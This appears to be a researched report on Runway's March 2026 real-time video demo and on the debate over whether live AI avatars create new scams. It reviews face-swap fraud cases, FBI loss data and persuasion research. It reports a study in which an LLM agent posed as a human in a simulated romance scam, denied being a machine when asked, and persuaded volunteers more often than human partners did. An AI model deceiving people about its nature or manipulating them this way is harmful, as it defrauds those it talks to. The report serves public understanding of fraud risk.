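# Runway's Real-Time Video Demo and the Fear of Live Deepfake Scams

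## What Runway showed in March 2026

In March 2026 Runway, a New York company that makes AI video tools, demonstrated a model that generates video in real time at a conference run by the chipmaker Nvidia. Such a model makes video at least as fast as it plays, so people can watch the stream and change it while the model is still producing it. In the demonstration, high-definition video began to stream less than a tenth of a second after someone entered a text prompt. Some of the press took this as a warning about deepfakes, which are videos, recordings or images that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. PetaPixel's *This AI Model Creates Video in Real Time* described the worry that a scammer could control an AI figure that reacts to a real person as they talk.

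Most AI video is still pre-rendered. The user types a prompt, waits seconds or minutes, and receives a finished clip. New Atlas' *Instant, real-time video AI is now upon us, for better and worse* mentions one such clip, found on social media, in which a fake Michael Jordan says things the real one never said. A clip like that can fool people, but it can't answer a viewer's question because every frame was made before the viewer started watching. In real-time video, the model makes each frame as the viewer watches and takes account of what has just happened. Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026) makes the same distinction and classes the company's own Gen-4.5, which turns prompts into finished clips, as pre-rendered.

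Runway sells such tools mainly to people who make films, advertisements and other media. The company says on its home page, *Building Real-World Intelligence*, that it has more than 60 million users. It also sells software developers access to its models and has a robotics business.

### The demonstration at GTC

Nvidia, which sells GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation in AI, held its 2026 GPU Technology Conference (GTC) in San Jose, California, from 16 to 19 March. In the opening keynote, chief executive Jensen Huang presented Vera Rubin, a new computing platform made up of seven chips and five systems the size of a server rack (Nvidia, 2026). Runway's model ran on this platform. Runway's announcement, relayed in the Creators Toolbox newsletter item *Runway announces "Real-Time Video Model"*, called the model a research preview developed in collaboration with Nvidia.

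The demonstration probably took place on Wednesday 18 March, though the evidence for that day is thin. New Atlas wrote only that it had happened "yesterday", and PetaPixel, on 23 March, placed it in the previous week. The only outlet to name a day is AI Productivity, a small site, in *Runway and Nvidia Demo Real-Time AI Video Generation Under 100ms*. It seems to have worked from the New Atlas article, since both misspell Nvidia's Vera processors as "Vero", and it may have inferred the date from New Atlas's "yesterday". The media section of Nvidia's live blog has no entry for Runway that would confirm the date.

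The demo showed a woman with brown hair and a black top acting out instructions as somebody typed them. In the images that PetaPixel published, she touches her hair, looks in different directions and stretches out an arm, and the screen around her shows a prompt describing the movement. PetaPixel reported that she changed what she was doing within milliseconds of each new prompt. New Atlas described the result as going from a still image to video on demand.

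Neither outlet reported that the woman could hear anyone or hold a conversation, and neither linked her to a real person. So, on the published accounts, the demonstration showed a figure moving in response to keyboard commands, not a deepfake or a video call. PetaPixel also cited a report from the website Interesting Engineering that the model had trouble keeping a character consistent, because AI video tends to drift from its source the longer it runs.

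The headline figure of under 100 milliseconds is the time to first frame, the delay between a prompt and the first picture. That is a real achievement when the usual wait is seconds or minutes, but it measures only how quickly the video starts. Video at 24 frames per second needs a new frame about every 42 milliseconds, so a model could start quickly and then fall behind. The reports describe continuous HD streaming but don't give the frame rate or how long the model could run before the picture degraded.

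### Which model it was, and whether anyone can use it

Runway did not name the model. A fair amount of evidence suggests it was a version of Gen-4.5, but none of it is conclusive.

Richard Kerris, who runs Nvidia's media and entertainment business, came closest to identifying the real-time model. *At Nvidia, the Story Is Becoming the Interface*, Runway's write-up of his talk at its 2026 summit in New York, quotes him as saying that Runway had got "their 4.5 software" running on Vera Rubin in a day. He called the result a milestone for real-time generative AI. The newsletter jerrodlew (2026), reporting from the same summit, called the model Gen 4.5 without qualification.

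But Runway (2026) had already announced on 5 January that it had moved Gen-4.5 from Nvidia's earlier Hopper chips to a Vera Rubin machine within a single day, and that announcement did not claim a first frame in a tenth of a second. Kerris may have been describing the January work or conflating the two events. The write-up of the talk doesn't clear this up, because it contrasts Gen-4.5, which took minutes to generate a scene three months earlier, with "the new model", which does so instantly. A trade newsletter, RCTV's *AI Video Weekly Roundup* (2026), also linked the demonstration to Gen-4.5, but it wrongly treated Gen-4.5 as unreleased, so it is a poor source on this point.

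The model has no confirmed name, and neither company has said publicly whether it was a version of Gen-4.5.

The model in the March demo was most likely a derivative of Gen-4.5, because Runway builds its real-time models by retraining existing ones. Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026), published in September, describes retraining a finished base model "such as Gen-4.5" to produce frames quickly, one after another.

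The amount of hardware used is just as unclear, because neither Runway nor Nvidia has published how many GPUs the model ran on. New Atlas listed the contents of a full Vera Rubin rack, with 36 central processors, 72 GPUs and 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory, but the demonstration may have used only part of it. The cost of running such a stream is therefore unknown.

The model also does not appear to have gone on sale. RCTV reported on 20 March that there was no launch date and that cloud companies would not have Vera Rubin machines until the second half of the year. In September Runway was still presenting real-time video steered by prompts as a line of research. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* (2026) covers the following weeks up to 20 November. Its entries are mostly for other companies' image and video models, along with an advertising tool and an app builder, and none is for the release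 of the model from GTC.

The most similar public model is GWM Worlds 2, which Runway previewed on 3 September. It generates video with sound at 24 frames per second in 720p, the lower of the two common HD resolutions. Users steer it with short written actions for a character or the scene, which can include a line for the character to speak. Trying it requires filling in a contact form. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) says that typing actions is too slow for live use, so the company's demo ties ready-made prompts to keys and mouse buttons. Typing would also be too slow for a scammer who had to enter every nod and smile during a call.

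### Runway Characters

Runway already had a product that didn't require typing. On 9 March 2026, about a week before GTC opened, it launched Runway Characters, which turns a single image into a talking figure that people can converse with live. Characters is based on GWM-1, a family of real-time models that Runway built on top of Gen-4.5 and announced in December 2025. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) lists a variant for conversational characters, then called GWM Avatars.

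A customer creates a character by supplying one picture and choosing a voice, a personality and the knowledge it draws on. The picture can show a cartoon mascot or a photorealistic human, and the model needs no extra training for each new face. In its launch announcement, Runway (2026) proposed customer support, teaching and marketing as uses, and suggested that companies might base characters on their real customer service staff. The BBC and the studio Silverside were already using the product. Developers could build their own characters from the first day, while consumers could use preset ones in Runway's web app.

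During a conversation, a voice agent listens to the user, composes an answer and speaks it. A separate video model animates the face to match that speech, and the picture and sound reach the user together. *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an inside account of the system and reports measurements from the working service between 16 August and 4 October, when it was already an ordinary commercial product.

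This kind of figure is a generated avatar, meaning that the model makes every frame of it, usually from one image and a stream of speech. In a face swap, a real person sits in front of a camera and software puts somebody else's face over theirs. The face on the screen follows that person's expressions, and the words are usually their own. A support agent made with Runway Characters has no human performer. Its words come from the voice agent and its expressions from the video model, so one operator could in principle run many conversations at once.

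The delay that matters in a conversation is turn delay, the pause between one speaker stopping and the avatar starting to answer, which is different from the delay in Runway's headline figure. Agarwal and colleagues measured a median turn delay of 2.1 seconds for Characters, compared with about 0.2 seconds between people. The voice agent accounted for most of the 2.1 seconds, so a faster first frame would do little to shorten it. Characters is also slow to start a session, with the first frames appearing between 5.4 and 9.9 seconds after the system began work on it. This would hardly matter on a call, because the wait comes before the conversation begins.

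In an engineering post dated 4 May, Runway (2026) described features added to the product, including instant voice cloning, which copies a voice from an audio sample. It said that characters could now see through the user's webcam or look at a shared screen, and could take actions during a conversation, such as looking up the status of an order. They could also join meetings on Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams, where they would see, hear and respond to the other participants.

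This is much closer to what the press feared than the woman at GTC, who moved when someone typed. A character could listen to a stranger on a video call and answer aloud, with a face taken from one photograph and a voice copied from a recording, though customers are subject to Runway's rules on identity and consent.

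## The case that live AI avatars will bring new scams

The warning about scams began as a few sentences in two short news articles. PetaPixel's article of 23 March was mostly about speed, live broadcasts and games, with one sentence on the idea of a scammer-controlled avatar. It added that unnamed "others" expected the technology to make fakes even harder to spot.

New Atlas worried more about persuasion than theft. Its writer admitted to falling for AI videos on social media more often than before, and expected such videos to start being generated in real time. Their makers could start from real images, tailor the video to the viewer, and perhaps have it respond to the viewer's body language. These techniques could be used for advertising or propaganda as easily as for fraud. New Atlas thought that scammers did not have the technology yet, since the demonstration had run on a supercomputer,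 but that governments and corporations could get it.

Neither article quotes anyone who studies fraud or forensics. New Atlas lists Runway as its only source, so the predictions about persuasion appear to be the writer's own. They may be right, but the article offers no evidence for them.

### Where the coverage came from

PetaPixel probably added the scam warning itself. It took its technical details, including a comparison with game engines, from a report by Interesting Engineering, but does not credit that report with the warning. The report appears to have been about speed. Its opening lines, which Schonauer (2026) reproduced in *State of the Art*, a digest for photographers, suggest that speed may now matter as much as realism in AI video. A day later, Schonauer asked in the headline of a second digest, *What We Learned This Week* (2026), whether the model would change advertising.

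Several other sites repeated the news without adding reporting on fraud. PhotoWorkout's *Runway and NVIDIA Demonstrate AI Video Generation in Real Time* cites Interesting Engineering and makes the same comparison with a Google project as PetaPixel. It goes further than PetaPixel in warning of impersonation on live calls "at a scale we haven't seen before", again without citing an expert. Carat's newsletter item *Type it. Watch it appear. Runway's real-time trick* (2026) gives the same memory figure and the same range for the length of an eye blink as New Atlas. AI Productivity repeats New Atlas's misspelling of the chip's name.

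DevX's *Real-Time Video AI Debuts With Sub-100ms Latency* is the least reliable of these. It attributes New Atlas's opening sentences to "the presenter", so the New Atlas writer's blunt warning about what was coming appears to be from the person giving the demonstration. RCTV treated the demonstration as news about speed and cost. The scam warnings in the March coverage came from PetaPixel and New Atlas, and other sites repeated them.

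The fullest version of the argument came from Runway itself, about a week before the demonstration. In *Building Interactive AI Characters Responsibly*, published on the company's website, McDowell (2026) wrote that an interactive avatar, unlike a pre-recorded deepfake, can answer questions, adapt to the situation and overcome objections. A scammer posing as a grandchild becomes far more convincing when the avatar can hold a conversation, and a fake bank official becomes more coercive. McDowell argued that this should work because people read sincerity in eye contact and attention in a nod, and an avatar can produce both every time, whether or not it deserves trust.

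McDowell thought that few people would mistake an avatar for a real person yet, but expected that to change very quickly. Runway sells avatars and so has a reason to play down this risk, which makes the admission more credible than the same claim from a firm selling protection against it. But the admission also partly serves Runway's interest, because it can make the product seem powerful to customers.

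### The argument in its strongest form

None of these sources sets out the whole argument. Put together, it has four premises:

1. People treat a face that responds to them as proof of who they are talking to.
2. Real-time generation lets a fake face respond, so the proof no longer works.
3. Software can hold many conversations at once, while a human performer can appear on only one call at a time.
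4. The fake can adapt what it says and does to the person it is talking to.

If all of this is true, scammers would no longer need a performer for every video call. A small group could impersonate people to thousands of victims at once and tell each victim the story most likely to deceive them.

The press asserts most of this with little argument. PetaPixel states that a fake can respond and leaves the reader to assume that the response would be convincing. Its scenario has a person controlling the avatar, so it makes no claim about thousands of calls. PhotoWorkout does claim scale but doesn't explain where it would come from. New Atlas asserts that the fake will adapt, but qualifies the part about body language with "potentially". Runway promotes the same quality as a benefit in *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction*, which describes the future of online interaction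 as video that is "responsive, personalized, alive".

In June, St. Clair (2026) gave a reason for the premise about proof in *Don't be fooled by scammer deepfakes*, a short piece on the website Boing Boing. Scammers used to give themselves away by avoiding video calls, but live deepfakes remove that clue.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations, mostly in Southeast Asia. In this fraud, scammers spend weeks befriending or courting someone online, then steer them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Insiders said that workers routinely used AI face swaps to appear on camera in brief "verification" calls. Scammers' use of these calls suggests that targets accept a moving face as proof of identity.

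A video call scam may not need a face that can respond. *Don't Trust a Familiar Face in a Video Call Scam* (David, 2026) describes an FBI alert about fake meetings in which attackers play recorded webcam clips of earlier victims and blame the lack of conversation on broken audio.

Deepfakes can respond live, but they could already do so before Runway's demonstration in March. Six months earlier, *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) described real-time deepfakes as already convincing and named phishing on video calls as the result. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), which breaks this kind of fraud into stages, points out that a fake only has to be plausible to somebody who is upset and short of time.

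With a face swap, a human still has to do the talking. So the claim that avatars will bring new scams, rather than just more of the existing ones, depends mainly on whether software can run a persuasive conversation on its own.

### Can software run the conversation?

Most of the work in romance-baiting looks easy to automate. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust, mostly by sending scripted text messages. The other 13% were managers, who handled the theft, the money laundering and the technology.

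To test whether software could win trust as well as a person could, the researchers had 22 volunteers chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an agent built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o for summaries, management and backup. Both partners worked from agendas based on real scam playbooks. The rules banned voice notes, calls and video, so all the conversations were in text.

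On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten of the 22 volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also rated the AI higher for overall trust (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. Some briefly suspected that they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them convinced themselves otherwise. One asked outright if it was a machine, accepted the denial, and became convinced that the partner was a programmer who worked from home and missed his parents.

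The experiment was small, and it probably makes the AI look better against human scammers than it is. The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training, while a real scammer may have months of practice. They also recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, so the apps could explain part of the gap. Installing free software is a much smaller step than handing over savings, and the volunteers, unlike real targets, had agreed to keep chatting every day. On the other hand, people recruited around a university are likely to know more about technology than many victims of these scams.

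Some of the tactics that made the agent convincing would also be hard to use on video. It waited before replying, sometimes for minutes, split its answers into bursts and added typos. When it forgot a volunteer's name, it only had to apologize for being forgetful. On a video call, even a few seconds' pause is visible, and Runway Characters typically takes about two seconds to start answering.

The interviews also show that scammers were far from automating everything. All 34 insiders the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies, which a worker then pasted into the chat. Fewer than 35% described pilot projects, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. The researchers heard of operations that had automated the first approach to a target, but of none that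 had fully automated building trust.

The main obstacle to automation was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. A talking avatar needs a video model as well as a language model, so it would have cost even more at the same prices. Insiders also agreed that senior staff took over to extract the money, because one mistake could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues nevertheless expect the earlier stages to be fully automated as models get cheaper and police pressure makes large compounds harder to run. It is therefore plausible that automation will increase the scale of scams, but the evidence comes from text-based scams and from criminals who had only begun to try automation.

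### How persuasive is an AI that adapts?

AI can be very persuasive in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 typed conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human, then rated it again. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

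The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims, which is useful to a scammer.

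Much of the advantage that the AI had in text should shrink on a video call, because an avatar has to speak. At around 150 words a minute, a 294-word answer takes about two minutes to say, and few people would listen to that without interrupting. A human caller talks at the same pace and no longer loses time typing. An AI scammer would still be formidable, because even the slowed-down AI matched coached elite debaters, whom a criminal gang could not easily hire in large numbers.

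Scams depend on getting people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. It also reports that the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people each chose one of five books. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61% picked a sponsored title, compared with 20% expected by chance.

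In the experiment closest to a scam, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI and 18 professional canvassers ask people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers. The effect on new donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months later, but a scam victim would already have lost the money by then. The researchers did not repeat this test with the AI slowed to human speed, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain in speech. The test also involved tiny sums and a real charity.

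These results support New Atlas's fear of persuasive AI more than its fear of AI that adapts to each person. The experiment with slowed replies suggests that the AI's advantage came from the volume of information it provided, and doesn't show that the AI gained much by adapting to the person it was talking to. The romance-baiting study is better evidence that adaptation helps, since volunteers praised the AI as an attentive listener, but it did not compare an attentive AI with an inattentive one.

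A scammer posing as a grandchild must instead sound like a particular person to someone who knows them. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this in typed chats. They built a system to imitate one team member, using ten years of that person's messages, and had 20 friends and colleagues judge it. In ten rounds, the judges compared the system with a friend pretending to be the team member, and chose the system seven times. In 20 rounds, they compared it with the real team member, and chose the team member 13 times. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from guessing.

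The game was also easier for the impostor than fooling a suspicious relative would be. Players were given a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, partly to stop them from asking about things like last year's birthday present. Few scammers would have ten years of someone's private messages unless they had broken into an account. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a similar project, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations built from a volunteer's messages failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Posing as an attractive stranger or a bank official should therefore be easier to automate than posing as a family member.

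None of these experiments showed participants a generated face, and the evidence from voice is also indirect. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played participants recordings of the openings of scam calls, some by people and some by AI. The participants knew that the set contained both, and the clips contained no requests, so the study measured whether they could recognise a synthetic voice, not whether a live one could persuade them. Runway Characters can see a user through a webcam, but these experiments cannot show whether an avatar that watches its victim is any more persuasive.

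### Experts who make the same case

Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who studies deepfakes, predicted such scams before Runway's demonstration. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (Lyu, 2025), he expected AI to generate entire participants in video calls, and scammers to use "responsive avatars rather than fixed videos". He gave technical reasons, which the March articles did not. Newer video models separate a person's identity from their movements, so they can apply the same movement to different faces while keeping each face stable. Voice cloning needs only a few seconds of audio, and consumer tools have removed most of the need for skill.

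Those are good reasons to expect convincing fakes, but they are weaker evidence that automated conversations would make money for criminals. Lyu also has a stake in the remedy he proposes. He argues that people will no longer be able to rely on their eyes and will need technical protection, including forensic tools such as the Deepfake-o-Meter, which his laboratory developed.

Similar warnings continued after the demonstration. In October, CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* reported concern that criminals could bombard people with highly realistic scams. It cited a figure from Doppel, which sells protection against impersonation, that fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake. Doppel stands to benefit from a low figure, and this one covers only audio.

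*How to Build Digital Humans?* (2026), a survey of methods for making photorealistic avatars, also predicts that impersonation will become a bigger problem as real-time generation spreads, even though its authors work on the technology themselves. The survey cites a fraud in Hong Kong as evidence that the problem had already begun. Criminals there used a deepfake video call to pose as a senior executive.

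## The case that live deepfake fraud was already here

That Hong Kong fraud is almost certainly the theft of about $25 million from Arup, a British engineering firm, in January 2024. It happened more than two years before Runway's demonstration, and by then romance scammers were also using face swaps to appear as other people on live video calls. A scammer using a face swap can already see the victim, answer questions and improvise, so there is a good case that the demonstration changed little.

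In April 2024, WIRED ran a headline saying that real-time deepfake romance scams had arrived. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* makes the same claim and describes fraudsters who change their race, facial hair and voice during live calls.

Only cases in which the fake face was live support this argument. Police and reporters also use "deepfake" for recordings, still photographs and cloned voices, so each well-known case needs checking.

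### The Yahoo Boys

The most direct evidence of live face swaps comes from scammers who filmed themselves. The Yahoo Boys are a loose collective of con artists, often based in Nigeria, who openly advertise their skills on Telegram. *The Real-Time Deepfake Romance Scams Have Arrived* (Burgess, 2024), published in WIRED, describes videos of their calls. David Maimon, a professor at Georgia State University who also works for the identity verification firm SentiLink, supplied dozens of the videos and had been monitoring the group for more than four years.

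In one video, an accomplice films the scammer at his laptop, showing both his real face and the false one. When the woman on the call tells him he looks different without his beard, he immediately replies that he had told her he was going to shave it, a response that a pre-rendered clip could not have given.

According to Maimon, the group began around May 2022 by altering video clips of themselves and sending them to targets. Over the year before the article, they moved towards live calls. They used phones or laptops and face-swapping apps that are often sold as entertainment. The false face copied the scammer's lip movements and expressions, and the head could turn, but the body stayed mostly still. Most of the scammers kept their own voices. They tended to use faces that came with the apps, which are suitable for inventing an attractive stranger but not for posing as a victim's grandson.

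No police force or court has confirmed any of this. Burgess could not identify the scammers or the victims, or establish how often the group used deepfakes. Scammers posted many of the videos partly to sell their methods, so they probably chose calls that went well, yet some of the fakes were still obvious. The videos are weak evidence of how much money the face swaps brought in, but they are strong evidence that live swaps were in use by early 2024, because viewers can see the real face and the false one moving together.

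### The ring in Hung Hom

In October 2024, Hong Kong police raided an industrial building in Hung Hom and arrested 27 people on suspicion of running a romance and cryptocurrency scam that used deepfakes. RTHK's *Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance* (2024), from Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported losses of more than HK$360 million (about $46 million) and victims from Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore. The ring had been running for more than a year and had hired digital media graduates as technical staff. A board on the wall ranked the best earners, and police said the previous month's leader had made $266,000.

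The scammers first sent their targets AI-generated photographs of attractive women. When a target asked for a video call, they used deepfake software. Police superintendent Iu Wing-kan said the technology transformed the scammers' appearances and voices into those of attractive women, according to The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech*. Changing a caller's own face and voice during a call is a live face swap, so this is the clearest of the three cases. The ring also disguised its members' voices, which most of the Yahoo Boys did not do.

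Police made these allegations at the time of the arrests. The $46 million is the total for the whole operation, including money from people who might have paid without ever seeing a video. The ring also depended on weeks of flattering messages and a fake trading platform. According to police, it used the face swap because targets who had fallen for a photograph eventually wanted to see the person move.

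### The Arup meeting was probably a recording

The Arup theft is the most famous deepfake fraud, and people often cite it as proof that criminals can fake a live meeting. A finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a video meeting about confidential transactions. He joined, saw people he took for colleagues, and afterwards transferred HK$200 million. Fortune (2024) reported that he made 15 transfers worth $25.6 million and realised what had happened when he checked with head office.

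The first reports emphasised how many people in the video meeting were fake. The South China Morning Post's *Everyone looked real* reported that this was everyone except the victim. Readers could easily picture a group of deepfakes discussing a deal with him.

Police gave a different account from the start. Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent, told reporters that the scammers had prepared the videos in advance and that the fake executives did not interact with the victim, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (5 February 2024).

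Hong Kong's security secretary gave the same account in June 2024 in *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator. Police believed that the scammers had built the meeting from public video and audio of the executive. After giving the instruction, the scammers made an excuse to end the meeting and continued by text message. The answer does not name Arup, but the amount, the date and the British finance chief match the Arup case.

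The victim's recollection fits too. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reported that he said the "CFO" mostly gave investment instructions and ended the meeting in a hurry. Arup confirmed to Fortune only that the criminals had used fake voices and images, which is compatible with either version.

The police were still investigating when they made these statements, so this is their working conclusion, not a court's finding. But they maintained it for almost five months, and no source that describes the fraud as live is as close to the evidence. The best-known "live" deepfake fraud was therefore most likely pre-rendered.

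This means the most famous example is not evidence that criminals were already faking live meetings, but it supports the stronger claim that they did not always need to. The thieves took $25 million with a deepfake that could not answer questions, because an employee listening to a senior executive may never ask any. A romance scammer has a harder job, since a victim who thinks they are in love will expect to chat.

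Police in Hong Kong described a similar fraud four months later. In May 2024 a worker at a trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting with a supposed finance chief from Britain, who told the worker to transfer almost HK$4 million. The Hong Kong government reported that the suspect had probably altered public videos and played them during the meeting.

The city's police had recorded only one other deepfake case by then. A gang had used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for loans, and obtained or sought about HK$200,000 in all between September 2022 and July 2023. The police had kept separate figures on deepfake fraud since 2023. By the end of May 2024 they had recorded three cases, and they believed that two of them involved prepared footage.

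Old cases are also presented as new. The Record dates Arup's report of its loss to May 2024, when the company's name became public, but the theft happened four months earlier. A $622,000 theft that circulated again in September 2026 appears to be a 2023 case from China. Neither case is evidence of what criminals have done with tools released since.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Fraud with fake executives continued in 2025. The best-documented case, which ended unusually well, began on 24 March, when a scammer posing as a chief financial officer contacted the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore on WhatsApp. An accomplice posing as a lawyer then called to stress the need for secrecy, and the director signed a non-disclosure agreement. The next day the director joined a Zoom meeting with deepfakes of the chief executive and others, and the day after sent more than $499,000.

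The scammers exposed the fraud by asking for another $1.4 million. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) reports that the director alerted the bank, and that police in Singapore and Hong Kong had frozen or seized all of the stolen money by 28 March.

Police did not say whether the Zoom deepfakes were live. The plot would have worked either way, because the false lawyer handled the phone call and the later correspondence. As in the Arup case, the scammers talked to their target outside the meeting and used the video to make their instructions believable.

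A South Korean romance scam is more likely to have involved live deepfakes. In April 2025, police in Ulsan announced action against 45 people over an investment scam that had taken 12 billion won (about $8.2 million) from more than 100 victims. The Asia Business Daily's *The True Identity of the '34-Year-Old Beauty' Who Stole 12 Billion Won* includes police footage of a video call with one of the invented personas. The footage does not show whether the persona was a live face swap or a recording, though the target would probably have noticed if the woman on the call never responded to them.

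South Korea brought 73 suspects back from Cambodia on a chartered flight in January 2026, according to *South Korea brings home 73 scam suspects from Cambodia* (Connor, 2026). Among them was a couple accused of a deepfake romance scam of the same size, apparently the same case. Arranging their return took more than ten rounds of video meetings with Cambodian officials, according to *73 Koreans linked to alleged online scams in Cambodia repatriated home* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

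Hong Kong police arrested 31 people in January 2025 over another deepfake romance ring, with proceeds of more than HK$34 million, according to The Star's *Hong Kong police arrest 31 who used deepfakes to scam victims* (2025). The Standard's *Police charge nine more in $34m deepfake crypto scam* reported that police have since charged 14 people with conspiracy to defraud. Courts may never rule on how such videos were made, because a prosecutor can prove that charge without proving that a face on a screen was live.

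The largest "deepfake" fraud in Hong Kong in 2025 seems to have involved no video. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine* (2025) reports that the biggest single fraud of the first nine months was a HK$145 million theft in which scammers used deepfake technology to impersonate an acquaintance of the victim. Lo's *Hongkongers lose HK$200 million to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used* appears to describe the same case in more detail. A merchant buying cryptocurrency mining equipment received WhatsApp voice messages in the cloned voice of a company's financial manager and sent the money in three transfers. The loss was about 18 times the combined total of the Singapore theft and the Hong Kong video-meeting theft of nearly HK$4 million.

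### How easy live face swaps had become

The best recent evidence on live face swaps comes from a 404 Media reporter's May 2026 test of Haotian AI, a Chinese program that works on WhatsApp, Zoom and Teams and is marketed to scammers. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes the reporter's shock at seeing his own face, down to the stubble and the bags under his eyes, on another person's body during a Teams call. The program ran on a gaming laptop, so someone other than the sellers has seen that a convincing live face swap does not need a rack of Nvidia's newest processors.

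beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World* reproduces a longer extract, which links the program to money launderers and to firms that serve scam compounds in Southeast Asia. According to the extract, the program's makers took in more than $4 million. 404 Media concluded that the program was probably based on free open-source tools, and that customers were really paying for technical support.

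Haotian is one of several such products. AI News' *The Ultra-Realistic AI Face Swapping Platform Driving Romance Scams* (2025) reports that United Nations officials had identified more than ten face-swapping tools that criminals in the region might be using to run cryptocurrency scams and impersonate police officers.

Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*, a post on a fraud specialist's blog, gives prices from $1,200 to $9,900. Those prices are low for a ring that took in $46 million but high for someone working alone, who can use consumer apps instead, as the Yahoo Boys did. At those prices, $4 million would represent about 400 to 3,300 payments. The estimate is rough because prices may have changed and some customers may have paid more than once, but it suggests an established trade that is still small next to an industry with compounds full of workers.

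### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received about a million complaints of online crime in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records that 22,364 of these complaints, about 2%, mentioned AI. They accounted for $893 million, or about 4%, of the losses. These figures don't show how much of the money went to scammers using deepfaked faces.

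| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | All reported losses | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
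| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

The FBI's breakdown by type of crime is less complete than its total, covering only about 13,500 of the complaints that mentioned AI and $799 million of the losses. A theft like Arup's would normally fall under business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into sending money. That category had only 135 complaints mentioning AI, but the average loss was about $224,000.

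The FBI published these figures on 6 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, but the complaints all date from 2025. Runway Characters and the model shown at GTC both appeared later, so none of the losses can have come from them. To that extent, the figures support the view that AI fraud was already here.

The FBI's figures offer much less support for the claim about live video. The FBI counts a complaint as related to AI if it contains any reference to AI. Somebody who lost money to a fake fund that promised to trade using AI would count, even if the scammers didn't use AI to deceive them. The FBI does not separately count complaints involving video, whether live or recorded.

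Most of the methods the FBI describes use text or audio. Scammers use AI to write emails in an executive's style, to keep up thousands of slightly different conversations with investors, and to clone the voice of a relative in distress. Investment scammers also use fake celebrity videos, sometimes on video calls. The FBI's clearest description of a live fake is of job interviews in which the applicant's lips don't quite match the voice. The FBI thinks these applicants usually mainly want access to the company's network, so the money lost is a poor measure of the harm.

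The figures also exclude victims who never knew that AI was involved. The men defrauded by the Hung Hom ring believed they were dating real women, so any who complained before the arrests would have had no reason to mention AI. The FBI cites the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment fraud as a sign that many victims do not realise AI played a part. That is plausible, but the gap alone can't prove it, because some of those scams may have used no AI.

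Larger estimates do not solve the problem. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put the true cost to Americans in 2025 at $148.2 billion for online scams and crimes and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI figure looks like the FBI's $893 million scaled up to include unreported crimes. If so, it relies on the same broad definition.

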